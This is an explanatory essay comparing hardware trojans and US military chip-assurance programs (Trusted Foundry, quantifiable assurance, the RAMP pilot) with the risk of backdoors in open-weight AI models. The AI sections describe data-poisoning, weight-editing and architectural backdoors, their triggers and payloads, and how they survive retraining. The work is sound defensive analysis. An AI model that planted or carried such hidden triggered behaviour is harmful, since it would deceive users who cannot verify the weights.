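# Hardware trojans and trusted-foundry programs as precedents for AI models from untrusted makers

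## How chips and AI models are made, and where a maker can hide something

An integrated circuit, or chip, is a small piece of semiconductor material, usually silicon, that carries an electronic circuit. A modern chip can hold billions of transistors, the tiny switches that engineers combine to build logic. Most companies that design chips do not own a factory to make them, because an up-to-date one costs many billions of dollars. They send their designs to a foundry, a factory that makes chips from other companies' designs, and the foundry sends back the chips.

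The customer cannot easily tell whether the finished chips match the design it sent. A hardware trojan is a deliberate, hidden change that alters what a chip does, makes it fail or leaks information. Security writers raised the possibility in the early 1990s, and the US Department of Defense first discussed it publicly in 2005. The department and other chip buyers have since tried many ways to prevent or detect trojans.

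People who use AI models now have a similar problem. Many developers publish their models' weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine how a model behaves. Anyone can download and run these open-weight models, but a publisher that controlled all of the training could have hidden a behaviour in the weights. Whether the chip buyers' experience helps here depends on how alike the two cases are, and especially on what the buyer can see.

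### One chip, from specification to package

Suppose a military radio encrypts messages with an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), a chip that engineers design for that one use.

The work begins with a specification, which sets out what the chip must do, how fast, and on how much power. The buyer usually writes it. Researchers disagree about whether an attacker can interfere at this stage. Beaumont, Hopkins and Newby (2011), in *Hardware Trojans*, a review for Australia's defence science organisation, report an earlier judgement that the specification was one of the few safe stages. But they thought that an untrusted party could influence any stage, and that a trojan could be as small as a changed paragraph in the specification. In the radio chip, such a paragraph might call for a weaker source of random numbers, which honest engineers would then build.

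In the next stage, logic design, engineers describe the chip's behaviour in a hardware description language, which looks much like a programming language. The code specifies which values move between the chip's storage elements at each tick of its clock. The design house controls this stage but usually buys some ready-made design blocks, such as a processor core or a memory controller, from outside vendors. A rogue engineer or a dishonest vendor can insert a trojan with only a few extra lines of code.

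Software then translates the text into a netlist, a list of standard cells and the wires that join them. A standard cell is a ready-made block of a few transistors that performs one logic function, such as outputting a 1 only when both inputs are 1. The design house runs the software, but another company wrote it, and a subverted version could add cells that correspond to nothing in the engineers' text.

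More software places every cell on the chip, draws the wiring, and writes the result to a layout file, usually in the GDSII format, which describes the geometry of every layer. The designer then sends this file to the foundry. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, list people who could alter it before production: someone who intercepts the transfer, an intruder in the foundry's file storage, or one foundry employee with access. Any of them could swap one standard cell for another from the same library, and the change would pass through normal production without anyone else's help.

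A mask maker uses the layout file to produce masks, glass plates that let light through in some places and block it in others. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of DoD Hotline Allegations Concerning the Defense Microelectronics Activity* (2020) describes how that military agency, which runs its own small foundry, combines several designs into one graphic file and pays a commercial company to make the masks. So even a government-owned foundry relies on an outside firm for its masks, and a change to a mask would appear in every chip printed from it.

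The foundry applies the masks to a wafer, a thin round slice of silicon, and builds the circuit by depositing materials in sequence. It holds the entire layout and controls every process step, so it has the widest choice of attacks after the design is finished. It can add, delete or alter logic. It can also leave the logic alone and thin a wire or weaken a transistor so that the chip wears out early (Tehranipoor, 2021, *Hardware Trojan*, University of Florida lecture slides).

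Finally, a packaging firm cuts the wafer into dies, each with one copy of the circuit, and seals each die in a case. Testers feed the chip inputs and check the outputs against the requirements. Contractors often do both the packaging and the testing. A dishonest tester could pass bad chips or sell rejects, and Beaumont and colleagues mention proposals for fitting a trojan to a chip after manufacture. Even an honest tester is unlikely to catch a trojan. Tehranipoor notes that factory tests target manufacturing defects, not functions that nobody ordered.

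### Trojans, triggers, payloads and golden references

Suppose someone along this route adds a few dozen cells to the radio chip, and these cells copy the encryption key to an output pin when a particular message arrives. The added cells are the hardware trojan. The arrival of the message is the trigger, the condition that activates a hidden function. Copying out the key is the payload, what the function does once activated.

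*TrojanLoC* (2025), which presents a method for finding trojans in design code, sorts payloads into four groups: those that change what the chip computes, leak information, stop the chip working, or degrade it, for example by slowing it down. A trigger can respond to a value on a few wires, a counter reaching a set number, temperature, or a radio signal from outside. Some trojans have no trigger and are always on.

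A hardware trojan stays hidden mainly because its trigger rarely fires during testing. In Tehranipoor's simplest example, the trigger fires when three wires carry the values 0, 1 and 1. Random inputs produce that combination about once in eight tries, so any tester would set it off within seconds. An attacker therefore uses more wires. If a trigger needs particular values on 64 wires, random inputs produce them about once in 18 billion billion tries. A tester who tried 100 million inputs a second would wait nearly 6,000 years on average.

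A trojan differs from an ordinary design error in being intentional, but intent leaves no physical mark. *Design for Assurance* (2023), on checking design blocks bought from outside suppliers, draws no strict line between a trojan and a flaw that tests seldom reach. Trojans are harder to search for, however, because engineers can look for errors by checking that the chip does everything in its specification, but to look for trojans they have to check what else it does, and the possibilities are unlimited.

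One way around this is to compare the suspect chip with a golden reference, which is a chip, design or model known to be clean. For example, an inspector could run the same inputs through a trusted radio chip and a suspect one and measure the current each draws. Extra cells draw extra current, so a consistent difference is a reason to look further. The inspector does not need to guess the trigger, but does need a trustworthy source for the clean chip or design.

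### Three positions a buyer can be in

In the most favourable case, the buyer made the whole design and distrusts only the factory, so it already has a golden reference in its own layout file. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) assumes that every step except the foundry's work can be trusted, including the testing afterwards. Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, likewise treat only the factory and the transport as hostile when they compare microscope images of chips with design files. Dorschel and colleagues also assume a clean finished design, but they consider only an attacker who swaps standard cells, because they think no practical defence is feasible against a foundry that can do anything.

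The next buyer designs the chip but uses blocks from outside vendors. Its layout file is no longer a clean reference, because any trojan in a vendor's block is already part of the layout, and a foundry that followed the file exactly would build it. The buyer can instead try to check that the block does what its specification says and nothing more. Sometimes it can read the vendor's code, but according to Beaumont and colleagues, vendors supply many blocks only as a netlist, which is much harder to follow.

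A buyer is in the weakest position when it receives only a finished product, such as an off-the-shelf commercial chip whose design it did not make and usually cannot see. *HOACS* (Hossain, Showers and colleagues, 2024) cites Department of Defense data from 2014 in which 72 per cent of the department's chips were off-the-shelf parts. It explains that the usual defences fail for these parts because the buyer has no golden reference. The buyer also has no netlist from which to work out good test inputs, unless it takes the chip apart and reconstructs one. It cannot add sensors to the design or divide the manufacture between two factories, because the chip has already been made. The maker of an off-the-shelf part can also hide a larger trojan than a foundry can. A foundry that adds cells to a customer's design must keep within the customer's figures for size, power and speed, but the maker of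 an off-the-shelf part sets those figures itself and can include the trojan in them.

Buying a second copy of a chip to compare with the first does not help much. If the trojan is in the design, every chip of that type has it, so the two chips' outputs will match.

Xiao and colleagues, in a table reproduced in Tehranipoor's slides, mark each of three parties (the block vendor, the chip designer and the foundry) as trusted or untrusted. Seven combinations have at least one untrusted party, and each is a separate attack model.

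| Attack model | Block vendor | Chip designer | Foundry | Buyer's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted foundry | trusted | trusted | untrusted | own design |
| Untrusted block vendor | untrusted | trusted | trusted | bought-in blocks |
| Designer with outside blocks and an outside foundry | untrusted | trusted | untrusted | bought-in blocks |
| Untrusted design tool or employee | trusted | untrusted | trusted | between the three |
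| Untrusted design house | untrusted | untrusted | trusted | between the three |
| Untrusted designer using trusted blocks | trusted | untrusted | untrusted | between the three |
| Off-the-shelf part | untrusted | untrusted | untrusted | finished product |

Researchers have studied some of these rows more than others. Rostami, Koushanfar and colleagues (2013), in *Hardware Security*, found that most detection techniques targeted trojans inserted in the foundry. Hossain and colleagues (2024) described two main lines of work, one on untrusted foundries and one on untrusted block vendors, and a shortage of countermeasures for off-the-shelf parts. Much of the field assumes a buyer with its own clean design, and most of the rest assumes a buyer who can at least inspect the blocks before they go into a chip.

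### One model, from training data to released weights

The making of an AI model has fewer steps. Take a language model that helps programmers write code.

The developer first collects training data. Most of it is text and code from the internet, and some is bought or generated by other models. The developer also chooses an architecture, the arrangement of calculations that use the weights, and writes the training code. The weights start as random numbers. The training code runs the model on a batch of examples, measures how wrong its predictions are, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many times. Further rounds of training on smaller, selected data teach the model to follow instructions and refuse some requests. The developer then exports the weights to a file and uploads it to a public site, usually with a description of the architecture and some code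 for running the model. Most publishers don't release the training data.

A model backdoor is a behaviour, trained or edited into a model, that appears only when a trigger is present. The programmers' model might write sound code unless a request contains a certain company's name, in which case it leaves a security hole in the code. In the terms used for hardware trojans, the name is the trigger and the security hole is the payload.

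*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), a survey from the Alan Turing Institute in Britain, names three places where an attacker can put a backdoor: the training data, the weights and the architecture. In BadNets, an early data attack on image classifiers, the attacker stamps a small pattern on some of the training pictures, and the trained model then misclassifies pictures that carry the pattern. An attacker can also change the weights, either directly or by training the model a little more. In the architecture, an attacker can add a branch of calculation that does nothing until it receives a trigger, which the survey likens to a trojan gate in a chip. The attacker can add this branch after training, through the software that converts the model for export.

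A backdoor's location affects how well retraining removes it. Childress and colleagues describe an experiment in which Langford and colleagues reset all the weights of backdoored image classifiers and retrained them on clean data. A BadNets backdoor, which is stored in the weights, then worked less than 2 per cent of the time. A backdoor in the architecture still worked 96.2 per cent of the time, because resetting the weights does not remove the extra branch. In a user study by the same researchers, only 37 per cent of the professional reviewers noticed an added branch.

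Still, the architecture is probably easier to check than the weights. Its description is much shorter, and many open-weight models use an architecture that other developers have published, so a reviewer has something to compare it with. There are billions of weights, and a reviewer has no similar reference for them. Resetting the weights doesn't help an ordinary user, because it discards the trained model, and the user would have to pay to train it again.

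### What a hash or a signature shows

Someone who downloads a model can compare hashes to check that the file is the one the publisher released. A hash is a short number that a standard formula computes from a file's contents. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, and with a good formula nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same one. If the user's copy gives the hash that the publisher posted, the two files are identical. A digital signature also identifies the publisher. The publisher combines the hash with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file.

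These checks guard against someone changing the file between publisher and user. According to Childress and colleagues, attackers did this kind of thing in December 2022, when they hijacked a component used by test versions of PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building AI models. A user who insists on the right signature can reject a package that an outsider has substituted.

But the calculation uses only the bytes of the file and no information about how they were produced. If the publisher itself trained a backdoor into the model, it signs the backdoored file with its own genuine key, and the check succeeds as it should. The check establishes that the file is authentic, meaning that it comes unaltered from the publisher, with any backdoor intact. The user still doesn't know whether the file is innocent, meaning that the publisher hid nothing in it.

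Chip buyers are familiar with the same distinction from dealing with counterfeits. Rostami and colleagues describe how dishonest dealers relabel chips or sell used ones as new, and how buyers catch them by X-raying packages or measuring signs of age. A new, correctly labelled chip from the original maker passes all these tests even if the maker hid something inside. This is one reason the Department of Defense went on to accredit the companies that make its chips, in addition to checking the parts.

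### Where this leaves the user of open weights

Downloading weights from an untrusted publisher is like buying an off-the-shelf chip. One organisation chose the data, wrote the code, ran the training and released the file, so no trusted party was involved at any stage. The user has no clean copy for comparison, and downloading the file again yields the same weights. Like a chipmaker, the publisher also decides what counts as normal for its product, since nobody outside knows how the model would have turned out without a backdoor.

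Other users of AI are in a better position. A company that trains its own model on rented computers is like the chip designer who distrusts only the factory, though if it trains on data sets from outside suppliers, it is like the designer who uses bought-in blocks. A publisher that released its data, code and full training records would give outsiders something to check the weights against.

AI models differ from chips in two ways, one that makes inspection easier and one that makes it harder. Weights are much easier to access than transistors. An inspector usually has to destroy a chip to see its transistors, while a user can read every weight exactly, copy the file for free and run as many tests as the budget allows. But a chip has a layout file that specifies what belongs at each spot, even if the buyer never sees it, and weights have no such document. Even an honest publisher would have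 to train the model again to say what a given weight should be.

A chip defence that works well may still be useless to someone who has downloaded a model. Many of the successes in hardware came when the buyer had a clean design. A method carries over to models only if it works without a clean design, or if something in the making of a model can replace that design.

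## The US Trusted Foundry program: accrediting people and factories

The US Department of Defense has used the Trusted Foundry program since 2004 to buy custom chips from makers it has vetted. The department accredits companies that design, make, package or test chips, and contracts with one commercial foundry for guaranteed access to production lines. The aim is to keep anyone who might insert a trojan away from the work, so that the department doesn't have to find trojans afterwards.

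### From a government factory to a contract with IBM

In the 1990s the US government made its most secret chips in its own factories. The National Security Agency (NSA) opened one in 1990, and the chipmaker National Semiconductor ran it, according to *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (Blessing, 2025). For other military chips, the Defense Department could choose among many capable US companies.

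By the early 2000s neither arrangement worked well. The NSA's factory had fallen behind, officials thought it too expensive to keep modern, and commercial chipmaking was moving to Asia. In October 2003 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, called for a strategy to secure trusted chips. The next year the Defense Department and the NSA started the Trusted Foundry program by awarding IBM a sole-source contract, meaning one without competing bidders. IBM was the only US-based company able to meet the need for leading-edge trusted chips, according to *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (Mak 2015), testimony to a House subcommittee from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency.

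The best-known public warning came shortly after the contract, in *High Performance Microchip Supply* (2005), a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the secretary of defense. The board said that foreign manufacture could expose classified designs and let an adversary insert trojans or make parts wear out early. It expected 59 factories worldwide to be using 300-millimetre wafers, the newest size, by the end of 2005, only 16 of them in the United States. Most of those 16 made a single kind of product, such as memory. At most three, and perhaps only IBM's, could make trusted custom chips for the Defense Department.

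The board did not think inspection could replace control of the factory, because it believed neither electrical testing nor reverse engineering could reliably reveal a changed chip. Randy Goodall of SEMATECH, an industry research consortium, gave some of the reasons in an appendix. He thought that fully checking a chip through its signals would probably become unmanageable as the problem grew. Imaging would have to resolve individual devices and layers through the package and whatever lay above them. Goodall also asked how the cost of such checks would compare with building or upgrading a small factory.

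These judgements were about the methods of 2005, and later sections test them against newer methods. But they explain why the department put its money into a supplier.

### What the IBM contract bought

The contract could run for ten years, with the government choosing each year whether to renew it. The government paid a set amount each year for prototype runs, production runs and licences for design blocks, and it could exchange some of one for more of another. It lost any access it had not used by the end of the year, an arrangement known as take-or-pay.

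Foundries often subsidise a customer's prototypes in the hope of large orders later. As the board pointed out, they have little reason to do this for a military customer that may want only a few wafers. Advance payment gave IBM a reason to accept such work. IBM also had to give two years' notice before retiring a manufacturing process, so that weapons projects could place a last order.

IBM made the chips in a commercial plant with extra security. The government could clear the necessary staff up to Secret, the middle of the three main US classification levels. A more automated plant needed fewer cleared people. IBM had to account for trusted parts throughout manufacture, whether or not the design was classified.

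The contract covered only the foundry's own steps. It did not cover design and mask making, which the board considered very high-risk stages because the people there work directly with the chip's design data.

### What accreditation examines

In 2006 the department began to accredit other firms. The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), the department's chip agency, set the criteria, and the program grew to include designers, packagers and testers as well as foundries using older processes. Accreditation allowed these firms to compete for government work as trusted suppliers, but Blessing notes that they did not get the yearly contracts with guaranteed business that IBM had.

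The Defense Microelectronics Activity's *Trusted Supplier Program*, a web page for buyers, defines trust as confidence that comes from assessing the people and processes behind a chip. A list in Chesebrough (2024), in *Building Mission Assurance with Trusted Suppliers*, a presentation by a contractor who does outreach for the program, shows what the assessors look at:

- security clearances for the site and its staff
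- systems for managing quality and for tracking changes to designs and processes
- a plan, procedures and records for chain of custody
- process controls
- internal and external audits

A facility clearance permits a site to handle classified work, and staff get personnel clearances after a background investigation. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency grants both at DMEA's request. DMEA reviews each accreditation every year.

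Chain of custody is a documented history of who held the materials and what they did with them. *Building Mission Assurance with Trusted Suppliers* (Chesebrough, 2023), an earlier presentation, describes logs of materials and personnel, along with line-of-sight monitoring. For the encryption chip in the military radio, the records would track the design from the design house to the mask maker, and then the masks, wafers and packaged chips through each later firm. An outsider who wanted to swap a mask or a tray of chips would have to get past the people watching and also make the records match the swap.

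A cleared employee with a legitimate reason to handle the design is harder to guard against. The clearance process may screen out a disloyal person, and controls on design changes may expose an alteration, but either can fail. Accreditation therefore makes a trojan less likely but gives the buyer no direct evidence about any particular chip. The buyer relies instead on a judgement about the maker and applies it to everything the accredited line produces.

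DMEA's web page lists eight kinds of service that it accredits: design, aggregation, brokering, mask making, foundry work, post-processing, packaging and assembly, and testing. Aggregation means combining several customers' designs on one wafer so that the customers share the cost of masks and production. A broker manages the supply chain for a buyer who does not want to deal with each supplier.

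A company's accreditation does not make all its products trusted. GlobalFoundries, which later took over IBM's contract, offers an ordinary commercial route through its US factories, an export-controlled route and a trusted route. A buyer gets the program's protection only by ordering through the trusted route.

In August 2014 the program had 64 accredited suppliers, 16 of which, including IBM, had factories. By September 2023, according to Chesebrough, it had 83 suppliers with 193 accredited services. Chen and Shen's *US DoD authorizes 83 domestic firms* also gives a total of 83. Chesebrough counted the government codes that identify suppliers' sites, so a company with several sites can appear more than once. The 83 included 16 foundries, the same number as in 2014, so the growth seems to have been almost entirely in other services.

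### Which chips the rule covers

In November 2012 the Department of Defense issued Instruction 5200.44, which set out when its organisations were required to use accredited suppliers. The rule applied to chips and related services that were custom-designed, custom-manufactured or tailored for a specific military use. In practice this mostly means ASICs.

The current version, the Department of Defense's *Protection of Mission Critical Functions to Achieve Trusted Systems and Networks* (2024), keeps that rule for "applicable systems", which include national security systems, systems whose loss or exposure would have a high impact, and others that officials judge critical to military or intelligence missions. If no accredited supplier is available, the head of the military service or agency buying the chip must consider the risks and approve any other source.

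The rule would cover the radio's encryption chip but not an off-the-shelf memory chip beside it, unless the memory chip's maker had tailored it for the military. Most of the department's chips are off-the-shelf parts, so the requirement to use accredited suppliers applies to only a minority of the chips it buys. Other parts of the instruction still require officials to assess the risks of all critical components, including commercial ones.

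Designers also have a strong financial reason to avoid custom chips. The board's 2005 report includes the defence contractor Lockheed Martin's comparison of two versions of a space system. The version with ASICs had one-off engineering costs of $30 million and took 27 months to develop. The other used field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose logic the buyer configures after manufacture. It cost $1.5 million and took five months, though it weighed 412 pounds instead of 260 and used about 60 per cent more power. A project that chooses standard FPGAs saves money and usually doesn't have to find an accredited foundry.

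As Chesebrough points out, the instruction binds the department's own organisations but not its contractors. Each project office therefore has to write the requirement into its contracts, and the contractors must pass it down to their subcontractors. In 2005 the board found that subsystem designers usually chose the chips, and that even the main contractors knew little about where those chips came from.

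The department can also waive the requirement. Blessing writes that it has often done so to save money or time, which has let many contractors get around the rules, but gives no count of the waivers. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the custom work has been done outside the program. The 2024 text at least makes a senior official responsible for each exception.

### Small orders and expensive factories

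The economics of chipmaking explain both why the department needs a program like this and why it has difficulty running one. The board estimated that military demand in 2004 was about $3.6 billion out of $214 billion in worldwide chip sales, or between 1 and 2 per cent. Custom chips accounted for only $300 million to $400 million of that demand, and the board thought even this figure was probably too high. A modern factory cost more than $3 billion to build, so a year of military spending on custom chips would have covered little more than a tenth of the cost.

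Masks add to the problem because a set for the most advanced process of the time cost over $1 million, however many chips the customer wanted. The masks alone would add over $1,000 to the cost of each chip in an order of 1,000, compared with about ten cents per chip for a phone company ordering 10 million.

Timing is also a problem for the military. According to Mak, the commercial market moves quickly to new processes and has no need to support old ones, while the armed forces keep weapons for decades. They need a few advanced chips when they develop a system, then old ones for as long as it stays in service. Neither order is attractive to a factory that makes money by producing large volumes of the same product.

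Owning a factory would give the government control over what the factory makes, but by 2015, Mak reported, a leading-edge plant cost several billion dollars to build and could cost several billion more each year to run. A later Defense Science Board task force concluded that the department could not afford to maintain its own trusted foundry. It recommended using commercial foundries under a strategy that did not rely on trust alone.

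The 2005 task force had also wanted a national effort to keep advanced chipmaking in the United States. One member, Thomas Hartwick, supported a trusted foundry and agreed that chip security was urgent, but dissented, arguing that rebuilding a healthy and very profitable industry was not the department's job. The dissent did not address how the department could keep a supplier whose main business was elsewhere.

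### IBM sells its factories

In October 2014 IBM announced plans to transfer its chip factories to GlobalFoundries, a US-headquartered company whose main investor was Mubadala, an investment arm of the United Arab Emirates government. When the sale closed in July 2015, the program's only leading-edge factories came under foreign ownership. But the board had described the program in 2005 as using US-owned plants, with a possible exception for selected allies.

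Mak criticised the department in testimony that October. Its strategy had addressed the risks of someone putting malicious content into a chip and of secrets leaking out, but not the risk of depending on one company. None of the other 63 accredited suppliers could offer leading-edge processes, by which Mak generally meant features of 90 nanometres (billionths of a metre) or smaller, and industry officials reported that customers had made little use of these suppliers. GAO found no near-term alternative to the former IBM factories. Mak blamed the department for leaving these questions open ten years after the board had called them urgent.

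The criticism of the department's planning is fair, but it is less clear that a second supplier was available. The board had found only one to three suitable US factories in 2005, and the department was planning surveys to look for more. The department could have paid another company to build up a trusted line, or prepared for the loss of IBM by stockpiling chips and funding other ways to check them. Each option would have cost money while the IBM contract still appeared to meet the need.

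In the end the department kept using the factories under their new owner. Blessing recounts that the US committee that reviews foreign investments approved the sale, and that the department reassigned IBM's contract to GlobalFoundries' American arm. Accreditation could continue after the sale because it applies to a site, its staff and its procedures, but it gave the department no say over whether IBM stayed in the business.

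*Optimizing the Air Force Acquisition Strategy of Secure and Reliable Electronic Components* (2016), a National Academies workshop record, includes the judgement that the program had no current alternative. Defence officials were trying to let projects buy a lifetime's supply of chips and to keep two former IBM plants available, in Burlington, Vermont, and East Fishkill, New York. They also planned to establish a trusted mask supplier in the United States. In the same year the NSA handed over its part of the program, and DMEA took charge of the contracts as well as the accreditation.

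### The 12-nanometre limit and the cost of access

In 2018 GlobalFoundries stopped developing processes below 12 nanometres, a commercial decision that affected the military more than the change of owner had. Chipmakers name processes by a size in nanometres, and a smaller number generally means a newer process that fits more transistors in the same area. In 2019 GlobalFoundries sold the East Fishkill plant to another chipmaker, ON Semiconductor. The program could still supply many military chips, but its contracts no longer guaranteed access to the most advanced ones.

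In May 2023 DMEA gave the GlobalFoundries plant in Malta, New York, its highest accreditation, Category 1A (Edwards, 2023, *GlobalFoundries Secures $3.1B DOD Microelectronics Supply Contract*). This opened the company's 12-nanometre process to trusted military production (Electronics360, 2023, *GF awarded $3.1 billion, 10-year DoD contract*). Five years earlier, the company had decided not to develop more advanced processes.

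The contract followed in September. GlobalFoundries (2023) described it as the third ten-year agreement of its kind, under which the government may spend up to $3.1 billion. The first order was for only $17.3 million. The contract covers prototypes and full production at the company's US factories, as well as design blocks and early access to new processes. An order in April 2026 was worth up to $26.5 million for one year's work in Vermont, according to HigherGov's contract database entry *HQ072723D0003-HQ072726FE051* (2026).

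The Department of Defense's research budget has a line called "Trusted Foundry", which gives a better idea of the yearly cost. The department put it at $49.2 million for the 2016 financial year and $52.9 million for 2017, and expected to need $52.8 million for 2019. But the line was $129.2 million in 2018 and $121.1 million in 2019. In early 2019 the department asked for $92.7 million for 2020 and projected about $111 million for 2024.

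Around $100 million a year is far less than the several billion dollars it costs to build a leading-edge factory. The military saves money by sharing a plant with commercial customers, whose orders pay for most of it. It therefore has to accept the processes those customers want, and in 2018 there was too little demand for processes smaller than 12 nanometres for GlobalFoundries to continue developing them.

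### More advanced chips

For newer processes the department has turned to Intel, which designs chips and makes them in its own US factories. In 2021 Intel agreed to provide foundry services for a prototyping project. In 2024 the department awarded it $3 billion for Secure Enclave, a program meant to give the military a protected source of state-of-the-art chips. The money came from the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidised American chipmaking. HigherGov's *Microelectronics Secure Enclave*, a budget database entry, lists a separate Air Force request of $105 million for the 2026 financial year to fund a program to oversee the investment.

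This again ties the department's most advanced chips to one company's commercial prospects. In November 2025 Blessing considered it uncertain whether Intel would stay committed in the long term to 18A, the advanced process that military users were planning around, and whether its foundry business could cover its costs. If Intel dropped the process, projects that had designed chips for it might have nowhere to make them. Blessing judged the department still unprepared for such a decision and recommended that users prepare alternatives and get regular updates on Intel's plans. A Defense Science Board report from the 2020s found that the department urgently needed a chip strategy, much as the board had in 2005.

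The rules have become more flexible. The Department of Defense's June 2025 instruction, *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics*, still directs the services and agencies to buy custom chips from accredited suppliers when these are available. Otherwise they may use other methods that their heads approve, or "evidence-based assurance", which means justifying confidence in a chip with data such as test results. Under evidence-based assurance, using an accredited supplier counts as one piece of evidence among several.

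## From the military GPS chip to levels of assurance: checking the process instead of the people

The Department of Defense began developing an alternative to accreditation because of a chip for military GPS receivers. The chip needed a manufacturing process that no accredited factory offered, so its engineers had to show that they could use a commercial foundry safely. The department developed the engineers' approach into a general method called quantifiable assurance, in which reviewers search the data from a chip's design and manufacture for signs of tampering. Meanwhile, the NSA defined three levels of assurance, which help the military decide how much protection a chip needs.

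### A GPS chip that no accredited factory could make

A GPS receiver works out its position from satellite signals, which an enemy can easily jam, or imitate to send the user the wrong way. The US military therefore introduced M-code, a stronger, encrypted signal, and set up the Military GPS User Equipment program to develop receivers for it. The program's second stage called for a small, low-power receiver card with a new custom chip (ASIC).

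In *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort* (2023), Victoria Coleman, then the Air Force's chief scientist, recounts how the program got permission to make the chip. She was presenting the conclusions of an expert panel that she chaired at the request of Congress.

Studies by the program and its vendors found no other design or technology that would work, and no requirement they could relax. Instruction 5200.44 still required an accredited supplier. The program asked the department's acquisition office to waive this rule, and the office refused, although Blessing describes such waivers as common.

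The program then wrote its own security analysis, in which it argued that it could use a commercial foundry and still protect the chip adequately by adding other safeguards. It consulted widely on the analysis, including with the Sandia nuclear weapons laboratory and the Joint Federated Assurance Center (JFAC), a network of government laboratories that examines military hardware and software. The acquisition office eventually approved the approach as a pilot for the rest of the department.

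Export law was a second obstacle. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations limit who may receive technical data about weapons, and many commercial foundries employ people who are not allowed to see it. The program solved this by leaving the military-specific features out of the design and adding them after manufacture. It also worked with other officials to clarify the regulations, and the government published the clarification in 2019. The State Department then ruled that the chips, as they left the factory, did not fall under the regulations.

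This kept military secrets from the foundry without requiring its staff to hold security clearances. But a foundry can alter a chip without knowing those secrets, so the program still needed its other safeguards.

The program took more than two years to get access to the technology it needed, and it invited bids for the second stage in December 2019. GlobalFoundries' nearest equivalent process was not accredited until 2023.

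Coleman thinks the case shows that commercial foundries can meet military requirements. By August 2023, the program had shown that it could get permission to use one, but the chips were still in design and verification, so it had not yet tried its safeguards in the factory.

The design checks had already run into difficulty. The program required its vendors to share all their design information with JFAC. But licences and non-disclosure agreements covered some of the blocks vendors had bought from other companies, and the files they delivered lacked several critical blocks. This limited how well the reviewers could rebuild the design and verify it independently. The missing blocks were also a likely place for a trojan, since the chip's designers had not made them.

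### What reviewers look for in production data

A modern foundry measures its wafers constantly, because small variations in a process can ruin thousands of chips. In quantifiable assurance, someone independent of the foundry examines the same records for possible signs of tampering.

A foundry moves wafers through the factory in batches called lots, and its systems record when each lot reaches each machine. If the lot containing the radio's encryption chips stops for six hours between two steps, somebody may have had time to interfere with it. Reviewers can also check whether the foundry processed the lot differently from others, and whether it made more chips than the customer ordered. Extra chips would suggest that someone was using the customer's design without permission.

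The method also covers the design stage. Software that places cells and draws wiring can arrange them to make a trojan harder to insert or easier to detect. Reviewers can also check records against each other. For example, the design team should have a verification file for every block it bought, and each of those blocks should appear on the chip's floorplan. A block on the floorplan without a matching file would need an explanation.

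Most anomalies have innocent causes. A wafer lot may wait because a machine has broken down, so a delay gives reviewers a reason to ask questions but is poor evidence of a trojan. A clean record is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the foundry supplies the data. Automatic logs may reveal tampering by an employee who can't edit them, but a hostile company can falsify its own logs. The same problem would arise if the publisher of an AI model offered its training logs as evidence that the model had no backdoor.

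### The RAMP pilot

The department tested quantifiable assurance in a program called Rapid Assured Microelectronics Prototypes (RAMP), run by Microsoft. The defence contractors BAE Systems and Raytheon designed three chips in a secure commercial cloud. BAE Systems designed a microprocessor for use in space and a chip combining analogue and digital circuits, and Raytheon designed a digital transceiver. Design began in November 2021. The teams sent their layouts to the foundries, Intel and GlobalFoundries, in December 2022, and the foundries finished the wafers in May 2023.

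The aim was to test a draft standard at the lowest of the NSA's three levels of assurance. The draft listed threats, safeguards against each, and the data that would show whether the safeguards were in place. More than 80 per cent of the GPS program's approach overlapped with the draft guidance for that level.

Both design teams and both foundries delivered the data. Companies already collected everything the draft asked for except the country of origin. This suggests that a commercial foundry could take part without changing how it makes chips. Much of the extra work came from doing things for the first time, and Coleman expected it to shrink with repetition and automation.

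Analysing the data was harder. Each company used its own format and level of detail, and people compiled the reports by hand. Reviewers received so much material that Coleman compares their job to finding small needles in large haystacks. Comparing different types of record seemed more likely to reveal something, but reviewers had no tools for doing this automatically, so they mostly examined one type at a time.

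Companies were also reluctant to share proprietary data. Some makers of design software required a non-disclosure agreement before a reviewer could look at their tools' output. These arrangements, which gave permission to named individuals, worked for three chips, but the panel doubted they would work on a larger scale.

The pilot showed that companies could supply the data, but it did not measure how often tampering would escape notice. It exposed gaps, inconsistencies and undetected vulnerabilities in the design data. Two red teams, groups that look for weaknesses as an attacker would, briefed the panel, but Coleman does not report that anyone secretly altered a chip to see whether reviewers would notice. The review of the manufacturing data was unfinished, and the pilot did not cover packaging.

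The department had assigned few people to the work. It reported less than one full-time government post and about three contractor posts for its pilot programs, and fewer than two posts in total for policy and standards. Another 215 posts covered all its research-funded work on chip assurance, and the panel could not tell how many of them dealt with this method.

### Trusting people or trusting data

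Congress asked for the review because of a disagreement over what should count as proof. The department had told its inspector general that it could not plan a move to quantifiable assurance until someone had proven that the method protected chips at least as well as the Trusted Foundry program did. A congressional committee replied in July 2022 that proving any security model is fundamentally difficult, and that the department might be setting a standard that nothing could meet.

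Coleman's panel had 27 members from government, the chip industry, defence contractors and universities. It met four times and presented its conclusions in August 2023 as a consensus. It recommended using both approaches rather than choosing between them, because they do different jobs.

The panel described the Trusted Foundry program as based on trusting people, and quantifiable assurance as based on trusting data. (The panel dates the program from IBM's sale of its factories in 2014, but it began in 2004.) The panel thought that accreditation mainly protects confidentiality, by keeping classified information from people who should not have it. Accreditation is a much less direct protection for integrity, which means that the chip does what it should and nothing else. The program assumes, without verifying, that good commercial practice produces an unaltered chip. According to Coleman, it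 is reasonable to assume that cleared staff have not subverted the manufacturing process, but impossible to prove it. Accreditation therefore had not been proven by the department's own test either.

The panel may have understated how much accreditation helps protect integrity. DMEA assesses controls on processes and design changes, and those controls can also make it harder to insert a trojan. But accreditation gives no direct evidence about an individual chip, so the panel's main point holds.

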